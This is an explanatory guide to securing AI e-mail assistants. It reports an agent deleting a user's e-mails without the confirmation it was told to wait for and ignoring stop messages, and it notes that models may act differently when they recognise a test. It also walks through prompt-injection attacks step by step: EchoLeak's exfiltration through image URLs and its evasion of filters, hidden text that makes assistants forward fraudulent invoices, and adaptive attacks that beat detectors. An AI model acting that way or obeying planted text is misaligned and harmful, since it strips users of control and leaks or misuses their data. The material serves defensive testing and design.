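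In the United States, legal duties depend partly on location. New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires bias audits of automated tools used in employment decisions. An audit of one version of a tool is weak evidence about its replacement, because bias differs so much between models and between tasks.

General discrimination law also applies. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software nearly all Fortune 500 companies use, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The judge did not decide whether the software discriminates. Gao and colleagues describe the case as the first to challenge algorithmic hiring decisions so broadly.

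## Managing an inbox

An inbox assistant reads whatever arrives, on any subject, and may be able to act on it, whereas a CV screener reads one type of document and returns a score. How much an inbox assistant can do varies between products, and often between users of the same product, because users can choose which permissions to grant.

### From summarising to acting in other accounts

The table lists the usual functions in order of the power they need. An assistant that has one usually has most of those above it.

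| Function | Access it needs | What a stranger's message could cause |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise | Read one message or thread | A false summary, or a scam in the assistant's own words |
| Search and answer questions | Read the whole mailbox, and often files | A false answer, with private data now in the same session as the stranger's text |
| Sort | Label and move messages | An urgent message in a folder nobody opens |
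| Draft | Write to the drafts folder | A reply containing private data or a false statement, if the user sends it |
| Delete | Remove messages | Lost messages, including warnings about the attack |
| Send | Send mail in the user's name | Theft of data, and fraud against colleagues and customers |
| Act in other accounts | Log in, book, buy, edit files | Almost anything the user could do there |

Many mail programs let users create sorting rules, and a rule can forward every future message to another address. An assistant that can create such rules can therefore send mail, and the forwarding continues after the session ends. A tool that only lets the model move messages to a few named folders is safer.

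Gmail's programming interface has a single permission for both managing drafts and sending mail, so a developer who wants an assistant that only drafts has to block sending in the application's own code. Outlook's interface has separate permissions for the two.

### Current products

Gemini in Gmail mostly offers the less powerful functions. It summarises long threads, answers questions about the mailbox and drafts replies for the user to send. Microsoft 365 Copilot does much the same in Outlook and can also use the company's files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a study of a security flaw in Copilot, reports that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024 and that it could not send e-mail by itself. Google and Microsoft also offer agents that do more, so a buyer has to check which functions the organisation has switched on.

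Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in the United States in September 2026, can use every function in the table. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), users decide whether it can send mail or only read it. It can also fill in web forms, make purchases and negotiate for users, and it keeps working after they close the app. It asks them before sending an e-mail or buying something, and shows them everything it has done and plans to do.

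Muse runs on its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud, next to a separate system called Sentinel. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) explains that Muse proposes an action, and Sentinel allows it, blocks it or passes it to the user. Muse can also use a stored password without having access to its text, which should prevent a planted instruction from making Muse reveal the password. But if Sentinel relies on a model to judge actions, an attacker may be able to manipulate that model too.

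OpenAI's Dots are about as powerful. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement from 29 September, describes an agent that works around the clock on its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Ortiz (2026) adds in *Dots opens up* that Dots can now sign in to websites with stored passwords.

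Since 2 December 2026, Dots have been on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, so a company may have such an agent before anyone has assessed it. For the agents that teams build and share in ChatGPT, OpenAI lets users require permission before an agent sends an e-mail or adds a calendar event, but somebody has to switch this option on.

Sharma (2026) reports in *OpenAI is giving ChatGPT Dots their own email addresses* that OpenAI has also begun to give Dots their own e-mail addresses. A user can forward a message to the Dot or copy it into a conversation without connecting a personal mailbox. This is a good use of least privilege, because the Dot receives only the messages the user chooses to share. But a forwarded message still puts a stranger's text next to the user's request, and a Dot copied into a conversation may also receive everyone's later replies.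 A company should find out whether strangers can write to the Dot directly, since the address would then be another open inbox that an agent reads.

### Why anyone with the address can reach the model

E-mail delivers messages from strangers, which is much of its value to a business. Companies publish some addresses, and an outsider can often guess the rest from one known address. An assistant that writes a summary every morning reads all the new messages, whether or not the user opens them. An assistant that only answers questions reads just the messages its search returns, so it may not read a message about invoices until the user asks about invoices months later.

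Spam filters stop a lot of hostile mail, but they mostly look for suspicious senders, links and attachments. An instruction planted in an email needs none of these and can read like an ordinary office request. Sender authentication can confirm which domain a message came from, but not whether its author is honest. Planted instructions can also arrive in calendar invitations, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list images and attachments as other routes.

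The user is much less of a threat than a third party. In their case study of an e-mail and calendar assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that the assistant has the same access as its user, so the user gains nothing by attacking it. A third party might want to steal confidential plans, hide an important message, or write to a colleague in the user's name, perhaps asking them to ignore a security alert.

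### One request through three designs

In one of the case study's example requests, a user asks the assistant to reply to an e-mail with the information its sender wants, using the user's recent mail. Suppose Brandt Paper e-mails Ms Okafor in purchasing to ask for an order number, and she gives the assistant this request. The assistant finds the number in an earlier message and replies. Now suppose a criminal has taken over Brandt Paper's account and added hidden text to the same e-mail, requesting the prices rival suppliers have quoted. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare three designs.

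The first is user confirmation, in which the assistant searches, writes the reply and shows it to Okafor before sending it. If Okafor reads the draft carefully, the rivals' prices stand out and the attack fails. Checking the draft is easy on a computer, since Okafor asked for the reply and expects to see it, but much harder when the assistant reads it aloud through a phone or watch.

A draft can contain data encoded in invisible characters, which even a careful reader can miss. Ordinary code can help by removing these characters before showing the preview, then sending exactly what the user approved.

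The second design fixes the plan before the assistant reads any mail. Written as a program, it might look like this:

```
wanted = ask_model("What information does the sender want?", message)
found  = search_mail(wanted)
reply  = ask_model("Write a reply with this information.", message, found)
send_email(message.sender, reply)
```

The hidden text can't add a second e-mail, delete anything or change the recipient. This protection barely limits an inbox assistant, which rarely needs a stranger's message to decide which steps to take. However, the plan has to be flexible enough for requests such as telling all regular collaborators about a holiday, where the number of recipients isn't known in advance.

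But the hostile message can still change what the assistant sends. When the model reads the message to work out what the sender wants, it may include the rivals' prices in `wanted`. The search then finds them, the next model call puts them in the reply, and the program sends it. The program follows the steps Okafor's request called for, in the planned order. Fixing the recipient limited the damage when the accounts office sent invoices to an internal address, but it doesn't here because the recipient is the attacker.

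The third design is the dual LLM pattern, which keeps the hidden text away from the model that calls the tools. But the quarantined model still reads the message and the search results, so it can write the rivals' prices into the reply, which the orchestrator then sends. The reply could also carry a new planted instruction to the assistant of the next reader, such as a colleague.

To prevent the leak without relying on Okafor, the developer has to limit what the model can find. The search could return only messages that Brandt Paper has sent or received, so the reply couldn't reveal anything from Okafor's other correspondence. However, people usually ask for information they don't have, so the assistant would be unable to answer many requests. Alternatively, the developer could write a short list of facts that a supplier may receive, such as an order number or a delivery address, and have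 ordinary code look them up in the company's records. Hidden text could then at most make the assistant send the wrong item from the list.

For everything else, the application can show Okafor which messages the reply draws on and highlight any that Brandt Paper has never seen. A source titled "Quotes from other suppliers" is easier to notice than a single figure in the third paragraph of the reply. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also expect that tracing the sources of the data in a draft will make human checks more effective.

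### EchoLeak

In 2025 a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot showed that an assistant can leak data even if it can't send mail. Aim Labs, the research team of the company Aim Security, found it and named it EchoLeak. Its official identifier is CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral describe the path the data took:

1. An outsider sends an employee an e-mail that looks like normal business but contains planted instructions.
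2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot's retrieval puts the outsider's e-mail into the model's input together with internal files and messages.
3. The instructions lead the model to include an image in its answer, with confidential details in the image's web address.
4. The program that displays the answer requests the image automatically, and the request carries the details to the attacker's server.

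The employee doesn't have to open the e-mail or click on anything, and would see at most a broken image. One session combined an outside message, internal files and an automatic outgoing request, which is the lethal trifecta. A buyer who looked only at Copilot's list of functions would have missed the outgoing request, because it came from how the program displayed answers.

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft had begun work on a fix by April and completed it on its own servers in May, so customers didn't have to do anything. Microsoft and Aim Labs made the flaw public on 11 June. Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a customer.

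Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing "concrete data exfiltration in a production AI system". That description is generous, because researchers had already shown leaks from other products and EchoLeak was also a demonstration. EchoLeak is more important for showing that an attack can get past several layers of filters. Aim Labs got past Copilot's detector for planted instructions, its filter that removed outside links from answers, and its restriction on where images could come from.

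Reddy and Gujral recommend firmly separating outside e-mail from internal documents in the model's input. Microsoft's changes reportedly included an option to exclude outside e-mail from Copilot's input in some situations. Excluding it breaks the path at its second step, however persuasive the e-mail is. But Okafor works mostly with letters from suppliers, so a Copilot that ignored them would be of little use in the purchasing department.

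### ShadowLeak and the Gemini invitations

ShadowLeak, a flaw that the security company Radware disclosed in September 2025, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research mode when a user had connected it to Gmail. When the user asked the agent to research their mail, an instruction planted in one message led it to collect personal details from other messages and include them in a web request. The request came from OpenAI's servers, not the user's computer, so a company monitoring its own network would not have seen it and would have needed OpenAI's records to find out what had happened. OpenAI fixed the flaw before Radware published its findings.

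One study attacked Google's Gemini assistants through e-mails, shared documents and calendar invitations. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (2025), lists 14 attack scenarios. Some ended in spam or stolen data. In others, the assistant streamed video of the user or operated household devices, because it could control those devices and other apps.

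The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical, then lowered the ratings to between very low and medium after Google introduced countermeasures. The ratings are their own estimates of risk, not counts of successful attacks, but they suggest that a vendor can greatly reduce the danger of specific attacks without solving prompt injection in general.

### Attacks on assistants in autumn 2026

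By October 2026, criminals were sending real companies e-mails with instructions planted for AI assistants. The security company Barracuda described one such campaign on 7 October. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the sample e-mail looked like internal correspondence and carried a password-protected attachment, aimed at the human reader, that led to malware or the theft of login details. It also contained hidden text that could make an assistant's summary present the message as legitimate or urgent.

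Barracuda also described an invoice e-mail with hidden text meant to add a false priority task to the assistant's summary, telling the employee to change a supplier's payment details. Both attacks can work even if the assistant can't send or delete e-mail, because the harm comes from the employee acting on false information that the assistant repeats.

The second campaign targeted assistants that can forward mail. Sublime Security, which sells e-mail protection, observed it on 22 October. Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, describes false invoices for about $88,000 in the name of a North American cybersecurity company. They went mostly to financial controllers and appeared to come from the founder or chief executive of the controller's own company. They included an invented earlier conversation and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire.

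Hidden text directed any assistant reading the message to forward it, with the invoice attached, to what looked like an accounts payable address at the same company. A rule that lets an assistant send mail only to colleagues would have allowed this. Forwarding also makes the fraud more convincing, since accounts payable would receive the invoice from its own financial controller rather than a stranger. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues had warned against exempting internal messages from approval because an attacker may want to deceive one of the user's colleagues, as in this campaign.

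Sublime tested the message on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in a summary, and some flagged it as an attack and advised the user to report it. Trent gives no figures for these outcomes. Contests such as LLMail-Inject, in which people attack a simulated mail assistant, are a better source for success rates.

Neither Barracuda nor Sublime reported that anyone lost money or data. Barracuda didn't say how far the campaign it described had spread, and Sublime's evidence consists of messages it detected.

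There may still have been victims. Users would notice little of a leak like EchoLeak, and a company that pays a false invoice will probably record it as ordinary invoice fraud, even if an assistant forwarded it. The evidence so far supports treating these attacks as real attempts with unknown success, which is reason enough not to let an assistant forward mail unless it needs to.

Attackers can also aim hidden text at security software that uses AI to decide whether a message is dangerous. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* calls this "indirect" injection and uses "direct" for an e-mail that tries to make an assistant act. Both are more commonly called indirect. Because these terms vary, a buyer comparing products should ask which attacks a vendor's detection figures cover.

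### Mistakes without an attacker

An assistant can also delete or send the wrong thing when nobody is attacking it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to an e-mail account. Yue asked it to suggest which e-mails to delete and to wait for confirmation, but it started deleting them without waiting. Yue sent messages from a phone telling it to stop, but they had no effect, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. Axios says the agent deleted files from Yue's Mac, but Yue's own posts were about e-mails.

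According to Yue, the agent had worked well for weeks on a small test mailbox, but the real one was much bigger. When the conversation became too long for the model, the software condensed it, and the instruction to wait was lost. A bigger model might have followed the instruction for longer, but the underlying mistake was relying on the instruction to prevent deletions. If the code that deletes messages had required Yue's confirmation, the agent would still have had to wait after the instruction was lost.

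The assistant could also e-mail the wrong people. To tell Okafor's "regular collaborators" about a holiday, it might identify them by counting recent meetings and e-mails, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest. This method could pick out a supplier Okafor is in a dispute with, or a recruiter at another company. Okafor would spot either name in a list of recipients, so the application should show the list before sending anything.

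Some simple limits help whatever the cause of a mistake. The delete tool can move messages to the bin, where the user can recover them for a while, and can be capped at, say, 20 messages an hour. The application can hold outgoing mail for a few minutes so that the user can cancel it. It also needs a stop button that cuts off the assistant's access directly, because a request to stop is only more text for the model to interpret.

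### When to ask for approval

An approval prompt can prevent both attacks and mistakes if the software enforces it and the user pays attention. It works best for actions the user can judge at a glance, such as sending an e-mail to an unfamiliar address. It does little against a false summary, because the user may rely on that summary when deciding whether to approve a payment.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. Meta executives told Axios that asking about every small action can lead people to approve requests by reflex. There is little published evidence on mail assistants, but data from a coding agent support the concern. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that the agent's users approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests were presumably fine, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless,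 but someone who approves requests that often may stop reading them.

In an older study of web browsers, *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. When the browser couldn't verify a site's identity, Chrome users went ahead 70% of the time and Firefox users 33%. Part of the gap may be because Firefox saved users' earlier decisions and so showed them fewer repeated warnings. People went ahead much less often when a warning was about malware or phishing. Whether people heed a warning seems to depend on how often they see one and what it is about.

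Suppose Okafor's assistant asks for approval 60 times a day, and one hostile request appears every 50 working days. Okafor would see

60 × 50 = 3,000

requests in that time, of which 2,999 are harmless. If the assistant asks only about the three actions a day that could do serious damage, the total falls to 150. The hostile request is then much easier to notice, provided that it is among the actions the assistant still asks about.

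The choice of those actions therefore matters more than the number. A reasonable division for an office might be:

| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Summarise, search, label, move to a named folder | No approval, but keep a log |
| Move messages to the bin | Approval for more than a few at a time |
| Send a fixed acknowledgement to the person who wrote | No approval |
| Send any other text | Approval, with the recipients, full text and sources on screen |
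| Forward a message or attachment, even to a colleague | Approval |
| Pay an invoice or change a supplier's bank details | Approval, and a call to a number the company already has |
| Delete permanently, or create a forwarding rule | Leave this to the user |

If this still produces too many requests, the user can grant a narrow permission in advance. Permissions in Muse can cover a single task, service, transaction or period, according to Axios. For example, Okafor could let the assistant send delivery dates to Brandt Paper until Friday, and the software would block anything else. This replaces a dozen hurried decisions with one that Okafor has time to think about. Such a permission works only if code can check its limits, which is easy for a date and a recipient but hard for an instruction such as "nothing confidential".

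Requiring the user's approval doesn't help when an intruder has taken over the account and answers the prompts. Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026) demonstrates this in a controlled test. With access to an employee's mailbox, the testers asked Copilot to explain who worked for whom and which conversations were in progress. They then had it draft a phishing e-mail to the chief executive in the employee's style. They didn't need a planted instruction, because they could instruct Copilot directly as its user. Protection has to come from secure logins and from asking for a second proof of identity before the assistant takes any action listed in the last rows of the table.

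## Testing an application before and after release

A narrow permission protects Ms Okafor's mailbox only if the software really enforces it. To find out, the company can attack a copy of the assistant that has invented mail, test accounts and no way to reach real recipients. The same procedure suits an extractor, a search assistant or a CV screener:

1. Write down the outcomes that must never happen, in a form that someone can check.
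2. Build a set of normal tasks with known right results.
3. Make attacked versions of those tasks by planting text wherever a stranger could put it.
4. Run both sets several times, and record usefulness and attack success together.
5. Show the testers how the defences work, and let them change their attacks and try again.
6. Repeat the test after every change of model, instruction prompt, tool or permission.
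7. After release, log what the application reads and does, and watch for the forbidden outcomes.

For the first step, Okafor's company could forbid specific events: a rival supplier's price leaves the company, a message goes to an address that isn't in the company's records, a supplier's bank details change, or a summary gives a wrong payment date. A requirement like "The assistant resists prompt injection" is too vague because nobody can check it.

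The normal tasks should include letters with legitimate requests, such as Brandt Paper's "Please confirm by Friday". Otherwise an assistant that ignores every request in the letters will appear to work perfectly. The test mailbox should also be as large as a real one, since Summer Yue's agent went wrong only after it left its small test mailbox.

To create the attacked versions, the tester plants text in message bodies, attachments, calendar invitations and old messages that only a search would find. Some of the planted text, such as an invoice with a false account number, should contain no command.

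An assistant that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so the rate means little without a measure of usefulness. Suppose one version completes 180 of 200 normal runs, and 12 of 200 attacks on it succeed. A version with a stricter filter completes only 120 of the normal runs, and 2 of the attacks succeed. Whether the stricter filter is worth 60 more failed runs depends on what the ten attacks it stops could have done.

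### Scoring by outcome

An attack succeeds when a forbidden outcome happens. Planted text in the input, or even in the answer, isn't enough to show that one did. An assistant that quotes a hidden instruction in order to warn Okafor about it has behaved correctly. But a warning doesn't rule out a successful attack, since some of the models in Khodayari and colleagues' web test warned about an instruction and then followed it. A search for planted instructions would also miss data injection, which contains none.

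Ordinary code can check most outcomes by comparing the outbox, the database and the log of web requests with what the task required. A false summary is harder to catch, so the tester should plant text meant to make the summary misstate a specific fact. For example, if a letter gives a payment date of 30 April and the planted text is meant to change that date in the summary, code can check which date the summary contains.

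Many testers have another model decide whether an attack worked. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Attacker Moves Second* that this model can be unreliable because the text it grades may fool it too. They checked all their successful attacks by hand.

It also helps to record how far each attack got. If the assistant tried to send a confidential price and failed only because the attacker's address had a typo, the test counts as a pass, but the developer should treat it as a warning.

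### The LLMail-Inject contest

The largest public test of an inbox assistant recorded each stage this way. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest, organised mainly by Microsoft researchers, in which people e-mailed a simulated assistant and tried to make it send a message its user hadn't asked for. Over two phases, 839 participants made 461,640 submissions containing 208,095 distinct prompts.

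The contest had four levels, which differed in how the attacker's e-mail reached the model:

| Level | What the user asks for | Where the attacker's e-mail is | What the attacker must achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A summary of the two latest e-mails | Second of the two | A set message to a set address |
| 2 | A summary of the ten latest e-mails | In the middle | The same |
| 3 | An answer about a project | Among the ten search results, if the search finds it | The same |
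| 4 | An answer about a budget | Among the ten search results, if the search finds it | A profit forecast from another e-mail, sent to the set address |

In the first phase, which ran from December 2024 to February 2025, the organisers combined each level with two models, Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o mini, and five defences, making 40 combinations. The first defence was spotlighting, which marks the outside text. Three were detectors: Prompt Shield, a text classifier that Microsoft uses in its products; TaskTracker, which checks the model's internal activity for signs that an e-mail has changed its task; and an LLM judge, a model prompted to flag injections. The fifth combined the other four.

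Participants knew how the defences worked and faced no penalty for failing. They couldn't see the assistant's answer, but they learned whether the search had found their e-mail, whether a detector had flagged it, and whether the assistant had sent a message with the right address and content.

Of about 371,000 submissions in the first phase, some 3,000, or 0.8%, passed every stage. The others failed at different points:

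| | Not flagged | Flagged by a detector |
|---|---|---|
| E-mails the assistant received | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Made the assistant send a message | 7,200 | 34,000 |
| With the right address and content | 3,000 | 21,400 |

The detectors stopped about 88% of the submissions that would otherwise have worked completely, but four in five of the e-mails they flagged would not have made the assistant send anything. A company that counted every flag as a prevented theft would greatly overstate its detector's effect.

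For the second phase, in March and April 2025, the organisers updated the detectors, added defensive instructions to the prompt, and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. They used only the first two levels, in 24 combinations. Nobody beat the full set of defences around GPT-4o mini, but the leaderboard lists three teams that beat the same defences at level 1 when they protected Phi-3, a weaker model. The organisers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show which measure helped most.

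The contest also shows why testers need to measure usefulness. Spotlighting stopped almost every attack on Phi-3 when the input was long, but Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't process the marked-up text, in which case it would have failed at the user's task too.

### How the defences compared

The share of submissions that succeed is a poor measure of a defence in a contest, because a team may try hundreds of bad ideas against one combination and then reuse its best e-mail on another. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also calculated what share of the teams that tried each combination eventually beat it. The first column below gives that share for level 4 with GPT-4o mini. The second gives the average number of submissions a successful team made before its first success, across all levels. The researchers measured recall afterwards by running each detector on all the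 attacks that had triggered the tool.

| Defence | Teams that beat it | Submissions before first success | Recall, first phase | Recall, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 | 60–68% | 43–49% |
| Spotlighting | 53% | – | – | – |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 76–95% | 90–99.8% |
| LLM judge | 32% | 506 | 99.4% | 96.5% |
| All together | 17% | – | – | – |

The LLM judge caught 99.4% of the attacks, but about a third of the teams that tried to beat it at level 4 succeeded. The 99.4% is recall over all the attacks, many of which were written with other defences in mind, and a team needed only one e-mail to get through. The average of 506 submissions covers only the teams that succeeded, and the number varied widely among them.

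Text classifiers did badly because many of the attacks read like ordinary office mail, which is full of instructions. The judge did better but costs more to run. It also wrongly flagged 5% of 1,000 real e-mails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose mail became public, while the text classifier flagged none. Using all the detectors together raised the false-alarm rate to 10%. If Okafor receives 60 harmless messages a day, the judge alone would wrongly flag about three of them.

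### Replaying the attacks on other models

After the contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues tried the collected attacks on models that had not taken part. They counted an attack as successful if the model made the unauthorised tool call:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% |
| GPT-5 mini | 47% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 32% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 23% |

Meta SecAlign is a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection. The attacks also worked outside e-mail. On GPT-4o, 37% succeeded against a simple coding agent, and versions reworded to delete calendar entries succeeded 45% of the time.

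These rates don't estimate everyday risk, because the attacks came from a contest in which hundreds of people kept whatever worked, and they are very unlike ordinary mail. To estimate its risk from the 58% rate, a company would also have to know how many such attacks it receives. If one message in 100,000 were an attack of this quality, about six attacks per million messages would succeed against an assistant using GPT-4o. Nobody knows the true share, and a criminal targeting one company could send it a hundred such attacks in a day.

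The replay can also understate the danger, because nobody had adapted the attacks to the new models. An attacker targeting a GPT-5 assistant would keep the attacks that worked and improve the rest.

Newly generated attacks succeeded less often against newer models. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 sort successful attacks into 12 families and then write 500 new ones. Of these, 90 succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini (18%) and 10 against GPT-5.2 (2%). The newer models may well be more resistant, but nobody had revised the attacks after they failed. A determined attacker would therefore probably succeed against GPT-5.2 more than 2% of the time.

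### Why fixed test sets flatter a defence

GPT-5 with high reasoning followed 23% of the contest's attacks. According to figures cited by Abdelnabi and colleagues, it followed at most 0.2% of the attacks in older benchmarks for agents. AgentDojo, the best known of these benchmarks, has 629 test cases with attacks, but they combine a few attack templates with many tasks. WASP, a benchmark for web agents, has 84 cases built from two templates.

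A fixed test set still helps developers compare usefulness and notice when an update has broken something. It becomes a less reliable measure of security over time, because developers can see the attacks and may train a model or tune a filter on similar ones. The defence then recognises those attacks but may miss new ones.

Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, measured how much difference this makes. They took 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and attacked each one with methods adjusted to it. Some of the defences were against jailbreaks and the rest against prompt injection. Most of the adjusted attacks succeeded over 90% of the time:

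| Defence | Weak point under a fixed test | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | As low as 1% on AgentDojo | Over 95% |
| Repeating the user's request | As low as 1% on AgentDojo | Over 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | 2% on AgentDojo | 96% |
| Three injection detectors | – | Over 90% |
| PIGuard, another detector | – | 71% |

Nasr and colleagues used an online contest with over 500 participants to compare human attackers with an automated search on a selection of tasks and defences. The search succeeded in 69% of these cases, and the participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

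The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power who, in the tests of detectors, could also see the detector's confidence score. A stranger writing to Okafor sees neither the score nor the assistant's answer, so the results may be too pessimistic for an office. But anyone can subscribe to a commercial assistant and practise on their own copy before writing to someone else's, so hiding the score and the answer gives less protection than it seems to.

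All 12 defences in the study are meant to make a model behave better or to recognise bad text. The study didn't test designs like CaMeL, in which software outside the model blocks harmful calls, so it doesn't show that they fail. Testers can attack these designs too, by looking for ways to cause harm using only permitted actions.

A small company that can't hold a contest with 500 people can still give two or three testers the design documents, a working copy and several days. At least one tester should be someone who didn't build the application, since builders tend to test the attacks they already thought of. If the testers find nothing, that is some evidence of safety, but as Nasr and colleagues point out, a test can't prove that a defence is robust, only show that it is broken. The test report should therefore state how long the testers tried and what they knew.

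### Published figures for current models

Model developers run such tests themselves and publish results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI also trained an automated attacker, which it describes in *GPT-Red* (2026), partly because its latest models already scored near the maximum on the usual robustness tests.

Attack success rates vary with the model's task. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. Digital Applied (2026) reports success rates of 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8 under adaptive attacks on coding tasks.

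TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect attacks on the three GPT-5.6 models succeeded 2.94% to 3.77% of the time on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate, while direct attacks on it succeeded about 0.05% of the time. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks in October 2026, so 2.87% succeeded.

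These figures can't be used to rank the models, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests use different tasks, attackers and numbers of attempts. Results for Opus 4.6 alone range from 0% to 78.6% depending on the conditions. The small improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol is meaningful only if OpenAI used equally strong attacks both times. TechRepublic also notes that the percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use.

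An outside benchmark that runs the same attacks against every model compares them more fairly. The security company Gray Swan runs one, and Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate recorded on it at the time. But a benchmark can't include a particular company's tools and permissions. A company choosing between Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 should read what each developer has published about injection, then test all three on its own tasks with injection attacks added.

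Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's awareness of being tested was linked to a choice it made. The audits examined general behaviour, not injection, and Anthropic said little about how much the awareness changed the results. Still, the finding is a good reason to fill the test mailbox with believable mail and avoid addresses such as "attacker@example.com".

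### Repeated attempts and tolerable rates

Even a low attack success rate adds up over repeated attempts, as a detector's misses do. At a rate of 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. Cutting the rate to 0.1% lowers that chance to about 10%, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts again has about a 63% chance.

Real attempts are not independent, as the figures for Opus 4.6 show. At 17.8% per attempt, eight independent attempts would have given a 79% chance of at least one success, but in the test it took 200 attempts to reach that figure. Attacks probably failed almost every time on some tasks and succeeded quickly on others. A calculation that assumes independence therefore overstates the danger from someone who keeps sending much the same message, though not necessarily from an adaptive attacker.

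How low the rate has to be depends on what a success can do. Suppose the company expects 200 hostile messages a year and will accept an average loss of £1,000 a year. The tolerable rate is then

£1,000 / (200 × loss per success)

A successful attack might cost £50 in wasted time if the assistant can only summarise, £5,000 if it can pay invoices up to a limit, and £500,000 if it can send out the whole mailbox. The last column gives the number of attacks a test would have to run, without a single success, to support the required rate with 95% confidence. That number is roughly 3 divided by the rate.

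| What a success can do | Loss per success | Tolerable rate | Attacks needed in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoil a summary | £50 | 10% | 30 |
| Pay one invoice, up to a limit | £5,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| Leak the mailbox | £500,000 | 0.001% | 300,000 |

The losses are invented, but similar figures would give the same pattern. A team can run 30 attacks in an afternoon and could run 3,000 with automation, but almost no company could run 300,000 realistic and varied attacks. The calculation also assumes that real attackers send the same kinds of attack as the testers. No published success rate for indirect attacks on a current model is near 0.001%. If a successful attack could leak the mailbox, the company should therefore remove the permission or require approval, and use the test to check that the restriction works.

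An average also doesn't show how large a single loss can be. If one leak would bankrupt a company, it shouldn't accept the risk just because the average loss looks affordable.

### Repeating the test after a change

Changing the model can change an application's test results in ways that are hard to predict. In LLMail-Inject, teams attacking GPT-4o mini had the least success at level 1, where the model read only two e-mails, but teams attacking Phi-3 had the least success at level 4. A company that had identified its application's weak spots with one model would have been wrong about them after switching to the other.

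The attacks also change. The text classifier caught 60–68% of the attacks from the first phase of the contest but under half of those from the second. A regular test should include every attack that has worked before and add new ones each time. Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so the company should use a fixed version where the provider offers one, and otherwise repeat a short test every week.

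When an application gains a new tool, its developers need to rerun the old test and add any forbidden outcomes the tool makes possible. If Okafor's assistant gains access to the calendar, these might include deleting a meeting or inviting a stranger to one.

### Monitoring in use

Testing covers only the attacks that someone thought of, so the company that builds an application also has to monitor it after release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* includes monitoring and incident response among OpenAI's own safeguards, and the application's builder needs smaller versions of both.

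For each request, the log should record what the user asked, which messages or pages the model read, every tool call with its arguments, what the software blocked, what the user approved, and the versions of the model and the prompt. The company can then find out which messages the assistant had read before it sent a suspicious e-mail. If the assistant runs on a vendor's servers, as in the ShadowLeak case, the buyer should check that the vendor keeps these records and will hand them over.

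Alerts work best when they concern outcomes and attempted actions, such as a message to a new outside address, a search that returns far more mail than needed to answer the question, or a sudden rise in costs. A blocked tool call deserves attention even though nothing happened, because the model may have followed a planted instruction and been stopped only by the software. One blocked call is probably a mistake, but several after messages from the same sender look like an attack.

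The company can also put a decoy in the mailbox, such as a quote from an invented supplier with an unusual price, and have code check outgoing messages and web requests for that price. No legitimate task needs the price, so its appearance is a strong sign of a leak. An attacker could get past an exact-match check by encoding the data, so finding no match doesn't prove that nothing has leaked.

These alerts don't detect false summaries, so someone has to compare a random sample of summaries with the original messages. A small sample will probably miss rare faults. If one summary in 500 is false, a sample of 100 has only an 18% chance of including a false one.

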